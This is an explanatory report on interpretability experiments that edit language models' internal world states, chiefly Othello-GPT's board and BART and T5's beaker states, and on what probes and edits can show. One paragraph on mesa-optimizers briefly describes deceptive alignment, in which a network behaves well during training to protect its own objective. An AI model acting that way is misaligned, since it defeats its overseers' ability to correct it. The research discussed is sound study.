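# Editing a language model's internal world state to test whether its outputs follow consequences

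## What is edited, and what a change in output could show

Editing a network's world state is a technique from interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The world state is the set of facts about a situation at one moment, such as the contents of every square of a game board. A researcher runs the network on some input, changes the internal numbers that represent one of these facts, lets the computation finish, and checks whether the output fits the changed fact. Researchers have tried such edits on networks that continue records of board games, language models that read about beakers of coloured liquid, and language models that act as agents. Some of the edits work very well, but it is less clear what their success shows about the networks.

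The best-known case is a small network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves, and it learned to continue them with legal moves. In one of their examples, square E6 holds a white disc. The researchers altered the network's internal numbers so that they represented a black disc on E6, without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that are legal with a black disc on E6.

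### Transformers, activations and probes

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words in a language model and single moves in Othello-GPT. It learns by next-token prediction. It gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. In this report, an edit changes activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

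The computation runs through a stack of layers, eight of them in Othello-GPT. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. If h is this vector and F is what a layer computes from it, then

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + F(h before the layer).

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. Since layers only add to it, what an early layer writes can remain for later layers to use. Layers also carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the last position can collect what the whole sequence implies. The network's prediction comes from that vector after the final layer.

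Researchers read the residual stream with probes, which are small classifiers that take activations as input and predict a fact about the world state, such as whether E6 is empty, black or white. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer and can detect more complicated patterns. A fact is decodable if a probe predicts it accurately on inputs outside the probe's training data.

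### Why a probe is not enough

A fact that can be decoded from a model's internal state may still play no part in its output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. A powerful probe can also compute a fact from traces of the input, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe's computation rather than the model's.

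*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes probes that predicted almost perfectly whether a language model agent would ask the user a question or go ahead and act. For one family of models, though, a simple predictor given only features of the prompt, such as which words it contained, scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The paper does not treat the fact that the decision can be decoded as its finding.

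An edit supplies the missing causal evidence. Millière and Buckner rely on the interventionist view of causation from the philosophy of science, on which X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. Editing Othello-GPT changes only its activations and leaves the moves and the weights fixed, so any difference in its predictions must come from the edit. Almost any large disturbance will change a network's output somehow, so a difference alone shows little, and the output has to change in the way the altered fact implies.

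Millière and Buckner also list three conditions that philosophers usually require before they say that activations represent a fact. The activations must carry information about the fact, they must influence behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and they must be able to misrepresent the fact. Probing tests only the first condition. An edit tests the second by deliberately creating an error, such as a black disc where the moves have put a white one.

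### Three ways to edit

Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the network on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a chosen part of the activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" gains on "Rome", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a common measure of the gain. With P for the probability of "Paris",

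effect = (P patched − P Colosseum run) / (P Louvre run − P Colosseum run),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it brings the probability all the way up to that of the Louvre run. The choice of prompts decides what the experiment can find. If the saved activations come from the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure locates where the network keeps the language of the prompt.

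Researchers can also add a direction. A linear probe for a fact amounts to a vector, and so picks out a direction in the space of activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, edited Othello-GPT by adding such a vector to the residual stream at every layer:

x′ = x + αd,

where x is the original vector, d the direction for the desired content of a square, and α a number that sets the strength of the push. Chawla, Hall and Lovato, in *MetaOthello* (2026), edited Othello networks in the same way and call the technique steering.

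A nonlinear probe offers no single direction to add, so Li, Hopkins and colleagues followed its gradient instead. They computed how far the probe's reading was from the desired board, worked out how that error L would respond to a small change in each activation, and moved the activations a step in the direction that reduces it:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

The researchers kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations over repeated steps until the probe's output matched the new board, whereas ordinary training adjusts the probe to fit the activations. They edited the last token position at every layer from a chosen one onward, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board from unedited positions.

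Adding a direction and following a gradient are both steering, so the best-known Othello edits are steering, although people sometimes call them patching. The standard example of patching a world state in the strict sense is the beaker experiment in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). The researchers gave language models two texts about the same row of beakers. At the end of one text the first beaker is drained, and at the end of the other the second is drained. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the run in which that beaker ends up empty into the run in which only the first does. The result should represent two empty beakers, a situation that neither text describes.

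Steering may create a vector that no input would ever produce, which makes the network's behaviour harder to interpret than after a patch. A patch copies only activations that the network itself computed, even if the combination is new.

### The scheme: B, B′ and the null intervention

Despite these differences, the experiments share a design. A researcher picks an input whose true world state is B, and a target state B′ that differs from B in some small respect, such as the colour of the disc on E6. An external standard, in this case the rules of Othello, determines the correct outputs for each state. The researcher edits the network's activations toward B′ and checks which set of correct outputs its output now matches.

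The scoring needs some care. Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. But two boards that differ in one disc can share many legal moves, so a network that nobody has touched may already get much of the list right. Hence the null intervention: the researcher edits nothing and scores the ordinary output against B′ anyway. In the Othello experiment this baseline was 2.68 errors per position on average, and the edit brought it down to 0.12. (The two lists are equally long, so each wrong move counts twice, and 2.68 errors amount to about one and a third wrong moves.)

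Text has no rules that list the correct next sentences, but the beaker task comes close to having them. An instruction to pour from, drain or mix an empty beaker makes no sense, so the acceptable outputs under B′ are instructions that do none of these things to either empty beaker. The baseline is how often the models write acceptable instructions without the edit.

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) describe the general scheme in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. They change the state of an ordinary simulator, edit the network to match, and compare the network's next prediction with the simulator's output from the changed state. In this sense, a fact is editable if editing it changes the network's output as a real change in that fact would.

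A fact can be decodable from a network without being editable. In one variant of Othello that Brodjian and colleagues tested, discs never change colour and every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's position determines its colour. Probes decoded this board perfectly, even from a network with random weights, but every attempt to edit it failed. This is probably because the network could predict well without representing colour separately from position.

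A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit in which either of two components can produce the right output alone, so corrupting one changes nothing. An edit may therefore have no effect because the network doesn't use the fact, or because it holds a second copy that the edit missed. A successful edit shows that the altered activations were enough to shift the output on the inputs tested, but the network may have other routes to the same result.

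### Three claims of rising strength

If an edit succeeds and the output moves toward B′, the weakest conclusion is that the output depends on the represented state. A shift toward B′ in the parts of the output where B and B′ differ is enough to support this conclusion.

It is a stronger claim that the whole output reorganizes to fit the edited state. On the Othello board this means that newly legal moves come in, moves that have become illegal drop out, and all the others stay where they were. Brodjian and colleagues measure the two things separately, because an edit can make the intended change and damage the rest of the output. Their Edit Index looks only at the part that should change. If e is the distance from the edited prediction to the correct output for B′, and u its distance to the correct output for B, then

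Edit Index = (u − e) / (u + e),

which runs from −1 for a prediction that matches the old world to +1 for one that matches the new. Edit Fidelity covers the entire output, with 0 for no improvement over leaving the network alone and 1 for an exact match. In one test on a simulated scene of two moving discs, steering reached an index of +0.38 with a fidelity of only 0.05. The pixels that should have changed had moved toward the new scene, while the image as a whole was hardly closer to it than before.

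The strongest claim is that the network selects its output for what that output would bring about. Unlike the other two claims, it concerns why the network produces one output rather than another. This would be model-based choice, in which a system predicts what the alternatives would lead to and compares those outcomes. In a state-dependent response, the current state determines the output without any such comparison. For example, holding an ice cube to a thermostat's sensor turns the heating on, but no part of the device has compared a warm room with a cold one.

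Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual actions in people and animals. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a goal-directed action as one that depends on its expected outcome, and a habitual action as one that a cue triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. An internal world state is useful for goal-directed action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality to try out alternatives before they act. But a system could have such a model without using it to try out alternatives. Evidence that it does would look more like what Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In certain positions, the chess engine Leela's representations of future moves are crucial to its present move.

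*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) argues that, in more capable systems, a network that must give good outputs for a wide variety of inputs may do better by searching for an answer, for instance by planning, than by memorizing one for each situation. The argument covers next-word prediction as well as training by reward, although Othello-GPT seems to have no need to search, because the legality of a move depends on the present board and the network was not rewarded for winning. A network that does search in this way is called a mesa-optimizer. The objective that guides its search has to agree with the training objective only on the training data, so the two can diverge on new inputs. Such a network might even behave well during training in a way that protects its own objective from change, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

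The difference between dependence and choice affects what we need to know to predict a system's output. If the system only responds to its represented state, we need to know that state and how it responds. If some process inside it compares outcomes, we also need to know which outcomes that process favours. Editing the world state alone cannot show which kind of system it is, because either kind would change its output.

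The evidence can be read in three ways. The first is that the network builds an internal version of the situation and computes its output from that. The second is that the network runs on many local rules, each of which ties a small pattern on the board to a small adjustment, and an edit switches some of them on and others off. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) offers support for this reading. The third is that the current state, in whatever form the network holds it, fixes the output, and no step compares what different outputs would lead to.

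## The case that a model predicts from an internal board: Othello

Othello-GPT provides the best evidence for the view that a network computes its output from an internal representation of the situation. Othello is a good test because a list of moves doesn't give the board directly. To know a disc's current colour, you have to track every flip since it was placed.

### The rules and a worked example

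According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line, and the trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot trap any disc forfeits the turn. A disc never leaves its square, but it can change colour many times, and a move can flip discs several squares away. The move list therefore shows directly which squares are full, but working out the colours requires tracking the flips.

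The first two moves of the federation's sample game give a position simple enough to check by hand. Letters mark columns and numbers mark rows. Black opens at C4, which traps the white disc on D4 and turns it black. White answers at C3 and turns D4 white again, because D4 lies on the diagonal between C3 and the white disc on E5. Black now has four legal moves: C2, D3, E6 and F5.

Suppose a researcher edits a network's activations so that they represent a black disc on C3 instead of a white one. C2 is no longer a legal move for Black, because it was legal only when it trapped a white disc on C3. F6 becomes legal, because the white discs on E5 and D4 now lie between F6 and the black disc on C3. The other three moves stay legal.

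| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | legal only before the edit | | | |
| 3 | white, edited to black | legal | | |
| 4 | black | white | black | |
| 5 | | black | white | legal |
| 6 | | | legal | legal only after the edit |

Four moves are legal on the edited board, so the scoring compares them with the network's four most probable moves. Under the null intervention, these are C2, D3, E6 and F5, which gives two errors because C2 is illegal and F6 is missing. A perfect edit gives none. An edit that brings in F6 but pushes out F5 instead of C2 still gives two errors, so the score also penalizes removing moves that should have stayed.

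No legal game leads to this edited board. With six discs down, White has just placed one of the two discs outside the centre, so at least one of those two must be white. Unreachable boards like this one are useful as a test.

### Training on moves alone

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The vectors for these tokens started out random, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Strategy plays no part in such games, so the best a network can do is spread its probability over the legal moves.

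After training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. It could have achieved this by memorizing games. To test that, the researchers removed one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and with it a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the remaining games made illegal top predictions in only 0.02% of test positions, although none of the test sequences were in its training data.

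The network therefore can't be relying on memorized whole games. This doesn't yet show that it tracks a board, because it may have learned move patterns general enough to cover the missing quarter.

### Finding the board and changing it

The researchers therefore trained a probe for each of the 64 squares. The probe takes the residual-stream vector x at the last move and gives probabilities for black, white and empty:

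p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)).

The matrix W₂ forms weighted sums of the activations, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, W₁ combines what is left, and softmax turns the result into three probabilities. At the best layer these probes misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes never got below 20% errors, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

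To change the disc on one square, they use the gradient edit described earlier, at the last position and from a chosen layer onward. The loss that the edit reduces comes from the probes' readings:

L = CE(edited square, desired content) + β Σ CE(other squares, present content).

CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when a probe gives high probability to the stated content. The first term pushes the edited square toward its new content, and the second, weighted by β, penalizes changes to the rest of the board. Values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 gave no clear improvement over leaving out the second term, so editing one square apparently disturbs the others little.

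If the board is edited in only one layer, attention in later layers can restore the old board. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions in the input. In one example, the researchers changed a disc at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the disc stayed changed.

The starting layer also matters. The best results came from editing the last five of the eight layers. An earlier start disturbs layers in which the board is not yet reliable. If the edit starts too late, the probe reads the new board correctly but the predictions don't change to match, which the researchers attribute to too few remaining layers to work out the moves. This is some evidence that the network works out moves from the board, because an edit that simply pushed up the probabilities of certain moves should work at least as well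 close to the output.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. The earlier figures, 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, are averages for the reachable boards. On the unreachable boards, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Since each wrong move counts as two errors, the edited model makes about one wrong move per 17 reachable boards and one per 33 unreachable boards.

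The unreachable boards are in principle the harder test, because no sequence of moves produces them and the network therefore cannot have learned from its training games what follows them. Its success on these boards is strong evidence against a stored table of whole positions, but weaker evidence against a collection of smaller patterns, since an impossible board can consist of ordinary lines of discs.

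### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda worried that gradient descent is so powerful that it might push activations far from anything the network normally computes. He considered the edits much stronger evidence than the probes, but thought a simpler method should work if researchers had really found what the network uses.

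He began by looking at single neurons and noticed that some were active on every other move. One neuron in the fifth layer responded to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. The network predicts moves for both players, and Black's legal moves become White's if every disc changes colour. It therefore makes sense for the network to represent whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

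A little algebra shows why linear probes had missed this. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t.

No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so a linear probe for colour will fail even if both m and t can be read. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects the original probes did this. Those probes' gradient would still have pointed toward a change in m, which may be why the original edits worked so well.

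Nanda and colleagues relabelled every square as mine, yours or empty and trained linear probes on the same network. Accuracy rose from about 75% with the old labels to 99.6% at the best layer. The edit also becomes simple. In the worked example Black is about to move, so adding the "mine" vector for C3 to the residual stream, once in every layer, turns C3 black. Adding the "empty" vector instead removes the disc.

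The table gives the average errors for these edits and for those of Li and colleagues.

| Edit | Null intervention | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour by gradient, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour by gradient, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
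| Undo the latest flip by subtracting a vector | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Adding a vector works as well as the gradient method for changing colours and better for emptying a square, where the gradient method left 0.11 errors. The erasures are striking because the network predicts as if nobody had played the move that filled the square, even though that move is still in the input list.

However, one addition in a single layer is usually not enough to lower the error, so the researchers have to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote, or that the network repairs its computation after an edit. The same kind of edit also fails on some networks trained on games with changed rules.

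The last row of the table covers edits to the model's record of which discs the latest move flipped, which Nanda and colleagues could also decode with a linear probe. In the sample game, White's move at C3 flipped D4. Subtracting the "flipped" vector for D4 should give the board on which D4 had stayed black, where B2 and F6 are legal and D3 is not. Across their test boards, this kind of edit removed about 70% of the errors, which is clearly less than the other edits removed, but the researchers did not expect this result. It is unclear what the network needs a record of the latest flips for, because a transformer with eight layers cannot track a game of up to 60 moves by applying the flips one move at a time, as a program could.

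The linear form also let the researchers trace where part of the board comes from. In the first layer, attention copies the tokens of past moves to later positions. The copied vector for each move points nearly opposite to the "empty" direction for that move's square (an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite). After this step, a probe can tell empty from full squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads, the units that do this copying, copy only the current player's earlier moves, and others only the opponent's. This fits the division into mine and yours, but falls well short of explaining how the network computes the flips.

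Late in the game, the network often represents the right moves in an earlier layer than the right board, which counts against the idea that it always computes the moves from the board. Editing the board still reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11 on 1,000 late positions, so the board influences the output even if the output doesn't depend on it alone.

### One board or 192 separate directions

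With 64 squares and three possible contents, the linear probes amount to 192 separate directions. A sceptic could say that this is a long list of facts and not much of a board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a common structure behind the list. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each content, and it turns the network's activations into a matrix B that ties the two together. The score for content c on square s is

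score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c.

The new probe uses the same three content vectors for all 64 squares. It reached 99% accuracy with a little over half as many parameters as the linear probes. Its square vectors form a curved surface that shows the board's rows and columns, although the researchers gave the probe no information about which squares are neighbours. They could also recover the older linear probes almost exactly from the new probe's parameters. The 192 directions therefore seem to reflect a more orderly representation, in which the network combines separate components for "D4" and "mine".

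Lee and colleagues then repeated the edits on 1,000 boards. They changed the disc on one square, or on several at once by adding the corresponding vectors, and the errors came close to zero in every case. The success of the combined edits suggests that edits to different squares don't interfere with one another.

Lee and colleagues' scoring also avoids a small problem with the earlier experiments, which took the N most probable moves as the network's predictions, with N set to the number of legal moves. Lee and colleagues instead counted every move with a probability above 1%, so the network had to get the number right too. But they searched for suitable edit strengths separately for each test board, so the near-zero errors are a best case, and a single strength for all boards might do worse.

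### Latent saliency maps

An edit can also show which squares a particular prediction depends on. Li and colleagues take a predicted move and note its probability. They then edit the discs on the board one at a time, run the network again for each, and record how far the probability of that move falls:

saliency of a square = probability before the edit − probability after the edit.

The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay by Kenneth Li, the first author of the original Othello paper, gives an example of how to calculate what D4 contributes to a predicted move at D6. The researchers run the network normally, run it again with the white disc on D4 changed to black in its internal board, and subtract the second probability of D6 from the first. They call the map made by colouring each square by this difference a latent saliency map.

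For the network trained on random games, the maps highlight the discs that make a move legal and almost nothing else. Li suggests that someone who had never heard of Othello could perhaps work out the rule from these maps. The maps add evidence beyond the error counts because they link each prediction to the discs that matter under the rules.

The maps leave out some discs that a human player would mention. On the edited board in the worked example, a move at F6 traps E5 and D4 against C3. If E5 turns black, F6 becomes illegal. If D4 turns black, the move stays legal because E5 is still trapped between F6 and a black disc. The map will therefore highlight E5 and C3 but not D4, although the move flips D4. Similarly, a move that traps discs along two lines remains legal when an edit breaks one of them, so the map highlights neither line. The network is right in both cases, but the method misses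 these discs because it changes only one disc at a time.

Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 games from human championships. Its top prediction was illegal more often, 5.17% of the time, and its maps are more complicated. The discs that make a move legal still tend to have high values, but so do many others. Li and colleagues find this natural because expert moves depend on the whole board. But the probes for this network misread at least 9.4% of squares, so some of the added complexity may come from less precise edits. Even if the maps are accurate, they show only that the prediction depends on more of the board. A network could have learned which moves experts tend to play in such positions without computing where those moves lead.

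### How much do the probes add to the move list?

The results so far concern one small architecture. In 2025, researchers trained several other language models on Othello games and matched the models' internal features to positions on the board without any labelled examples. The match was up to 99% accurate, and the different models had learned very similar board features, so the board is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. However, this is evidence about what can be decoded from the models, and a more recent analysis measured a weakness of decoding.

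Most of an Othello board is easy to guess from the moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how well a predictor can do if it knows which player placed each disc, and when, but never simulates a flip. The answer is 80% of squares, where always giving the most common answer gets 46%. Garg treats this as a floor and measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

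share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

A linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74%, which is below the floor, so the placement of the discs is enough to explain its accuracy. A nonlinear probe for the same labels reached 89%, closing 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty, where the floor is 81%, reached 99% and closed 92% of the gap.

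The 45% is probably too low. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did, whose nonlinear probes reached 98% accuracy. If the two sets of test positions are comparable, that accuracy would put the share at around 90% as well. The result for "mine" and "yours" is more important. A linear probe can compute very little, so the network must have worked out most of the effects of the flips.

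Garg's analysis tests only what a probe can decode, so edits are still needed to show what the network uses. The floor also depends on what information the simple predictor is given. Garg points out that adding rough rules for flips would raise the floor and so lower the share that the probes recover. A network that relied on many such rules might then look much like one that computes the board exactly.

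### What follows, according to those who hold this view

The essay in The Gradient makes the case with a story credited to Martin Wattenberg. Two friends often play Othello near an open window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which cannot see the board, starts calling out moves of its own, nearly all of them legal. One day the friends find birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their current game. When one of them secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

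The seeds stand for the activations that the probes read, and the prank stands for the edit. Li concludes that the crow has an "interpretable" and "controllable" representation of the game, but declines to say whether it understands anything. He is more definite about the networks, and thinks the experiment supports the claim that they develop world models and rely on "the world model to generate sequences". If so, the network and a human who follows the rules would make the same predictions and derive them from the same board.

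He slightly overstates the case when he writes that the later layers predict solely from the edited activations, without influence from the original moves. The original paper reports that a later layer restored the old disc until the researchers edited that layer too. Still, the edits show that the represented board can override the move list when the researchers keep the edited board in place.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, draws a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. It describes the network's internal board as accurate but imperfect. Because changing only this board changes the predicted moves in line with the rules, the paper finds it reasonable to credit the network with a "systematic understanding" of the game. How much this conclusion adds depends on what one requires of understanding.

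Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the claim more exact in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They say that a network contains a world model if some simple function, such as a linear probe, turns its activations into a simplified state of the world. To exclude trivial cases, they call the model learned only if no equally simple function gets the same state from the input, and emergent only if none gets it from the output. The board in Othello-GPT seems to be learned, since the probes do much better than Garg's predictor. As for whether it is emergent, the network outputs probabilities for the next move and was not trained to report a board.

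Their condition for a causal world model describes what the edits test. Let z be the activations at some stage, g the probe that reads the board from them, and f the rest of the network, which turns z into an output. Let h pick out the part of the output that matters, here the set of moves the network treats as legal. The board is causal if there is a function φ such that

h(f(z)) = φ(g(z)).

In Othello, φ is the rules of the game. The equation means that running the rest of the network predicts the same legal moves as reading the board from the activations and applying the rules. On ordinary inputs, the equation could hold merely because the board and the predictions both follow from the input moves. An edit produces activations that those moves would not have produced, and the equation still holds almost perfectly.

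The three researchers limit the claim in two ways. Their definition covers the current state of the world, and they deliberately don't require a network to simulate the results of actions such as moves. They also require the equation to hold only approximately, so a network can qualify even if it combines a world model with rules of thumb. They think Othello-GPT is such a network because it has an internal board and also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics in its predictions".

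## The same case in text: emptying a beaker inside BART and T5

Othello-GPT takes only moves as input, so it can't show whether a network builds a world state from ordinary sentences. Li, Nye and Andreas had tested this a year earlier in the beaker experiment, which was the first full version of the editing test in language.

The researchers used two language models, BART and T5, which have 139 million and 220 million parameters and are small by today's standards. Each has an encoder, which turns every input token into a vector, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to write the output. Both models had already been trained on large collections of ordinary text, and the researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) to continue texts about two small worlds.

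### Beakers, chests and keys

The first world, Alchemy, has seven beakers of coloured liquid. Each text begins with a list of what the beakers contain, always in the same form, followed by human-written instructions, such as to drain a beaker, pour it into another or mix its contents. The text never gives the resulting contents, but a reader can work them out after each instruction.

TextWorld generates text adventure games with rooms, chests, doors and keys. The models learned to continue transcripts of a player's commands and the game's replies. A player who hasn't opened a chest can't know what is in it, so a transcript leaves some facts unknown.

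To deal with such gaps, Li, Nye and Andreas use a concept from linguistics called the information state, which is the set of all situations compatible with the text so far. A proposition such as "the chest contains the apple" is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. Suppose we read that the only thing in the chest is an old key. The proposition is then false, but whether anyone has eaten the apple is still unknown. If the player then picks up the key, the chest is empty, although this is never stated. In Alchemy the text fully determines the situation, so the information state contains just one situation, the world state.

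### Reading a beaker from its own description

The probe for a beaker looks only at the eight tokens that describe its initial contents. Let x be the average of the encoder's vectors for these tokens. For each amount v and colour c, the researchers also run a sentence such as "the second beaker has 1 red" through the same encoder and average its vectors to get e(v, c). The probe computes

score(v, c) = e(v, c) · (Wx + b)

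and picks the contents with the highest score. Only W and b come from training the probe. The words behind x always give the old contents. If the probe correctly finds that a drained beaker is empty, the encoder must have carried the effect of the later instruction back to the beaker's description.

The TextWorld probe works in a similar way, but averages over all mentions of an object and classifies each fact as true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of cases that the probes and some simple baselines got right. A whole state counts as right only if every fact in it is right.

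| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

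Even for T5, the better model, the probe recovers the whole state in only 14.3% of cases in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld. The Alchemy figure is about what one would expect from the probe's 75.5% accuracy on single beakers, since it would get all seven right 14% of the time if its errors were independent.

The more serious problem is that 75.5% isn't far above the 62.7% you get by assuming that nothing has changed. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) reports that most beakers still had their initial contents, and many others were empty, often because of an instruction to drain them. In both cases you can find the answer without combining the initial contents with the instructions. These easy cases made up 87.6% of the data, and the probe was right on 86.8% of them but only 3.1% of the rest. TextWorld has a similar weakness, since a baseline that ignores the player's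 actions and always gives the most common answer from the training data gets 88.5%.

The linear probe may miss part of what the encoder represents, though. Li, Nye and Andreas also trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's vectors, and it got the whole Alchemy state right 53.5% of the time. But a decoder is powerful enough that it could have computed some of the contents itself. I therefore take the probes as good evidence that BART and T5 represent which beakers are empty, but weak evidence that they represent amounts and colours.

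The probes also showed where to edit. In Alchemy, a probe that reads the description of the wrong beaker does barely better than guessing the most frequent state, so each beaker's state seems to be encoded in its own description. In TextWorld, reading the mentions of a different object lowers the score by only one to three percentage points. The information is more spread out, so changing one fact by editing one object would probably be harder.

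### Copying the empty beaker

The patch combines two texts with the same initial contents, the first of which ends by draining the first beaker and the second by draining the second. It takes four steps:

1. The encoder processes the first text, which gives a set of vectors C₁.
2. It processes the second text, which gives C₂.
3. The researchers take C₁ and replace the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from C₂. The result is C-mix.
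4. The decoder reads C-mix and writes the next instruction.

The copied vectors belong to the same words in both texts, so they can differ only in what the encoder added from the rest of the text. If this includes that the second beaker is empty, the next instruction should not involve either beaker.

The table shows how often the models' instructions were possible under two conditions.

| What the decoder reads | BART, both beakers empty | T5, both beakers empty | BART, second beaker empty | T5, second beaker empty |
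|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, unedited | 20.4% | 37.9% | 21.6% | 40.8% |
| C₂, unedited | 16.1% | 29.1% | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| C-mix | 57.7% | 75.4% | 64.8% | 84.5% |

Without the patch, T5's instructions fit two empty beakers 37.9% of the time after the first text and 29.1% after the second. The patch raises this to 75.4%. For BART, the patch raises it from 20.4% and 16.1% to 57.7%.

The last two columns allow a fairer judgement of the patch, because the models sometimes use an empty beaker even when the text has plainly drained it. The measure from the Louvre example compares the patch with this natural limit. For T5 it gives

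effect = (84.5 − 40.8) / (87.2 − 40.8) = 0.94,

so the patch works almost as well as a text that actually drains the second beaker. For BART the effect is 0.65. The patch also does some damage. Instructions that fit an empty first beaker, which the patch should leave alone, fall from 93.0% to 86.8% for T5 and from 96.2% to 86.7% for BART.

Later descriptions of this result differ in how much they claim. Millière and Buckner call it tentative evidence for an approximate representation, which seems right. Andreas, one of the three researchers, wrote in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that the edited models "never" poured out a beaker edited to be empty. The original figures don't support this, since 15.5% of T5's instructions and 35.2% of BART's didn't fit an empty second beaker.

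### How much the patch shows

Kim and Schuster object that the copied beaker was always one that an instruction had just drained, so the patch might carry over only a trace of the word "drain" and not the beaker's contents. They suggest repeating the experiment with instructions that don't reveal the final state. For instance, one text could describe pouring green liquid into the second beaker. One could then copy that beaker's description into the other text and check whether the model treats the beaker as fuller.

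I think the objection limits the result but doesn't invalidate it. The encoder had to link the instruction's effect to the right beaker, and the decoder had to use that information when writing about that beaker. This shows that the output depends on a representation of whether the beaker is empty, but not that the models track amounts and colours in the same way. The scoring is also rather lenient, because a patch that only made the model less likely to mention the second beaker would score just as well.

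Another experiment suggests that BART makes little use of the rest of the state. In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on Alchemy in the same way and had it choose the most probable next instruction from a list of candidates. It chose a possible instruction 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for a random choice. When they also trained it to write out the beakers' contents, the figure rose to between 70% and 74%. Candidates in this test could be impossible for many reasons, whereas the patch concerns only beakers that the text has just drained.

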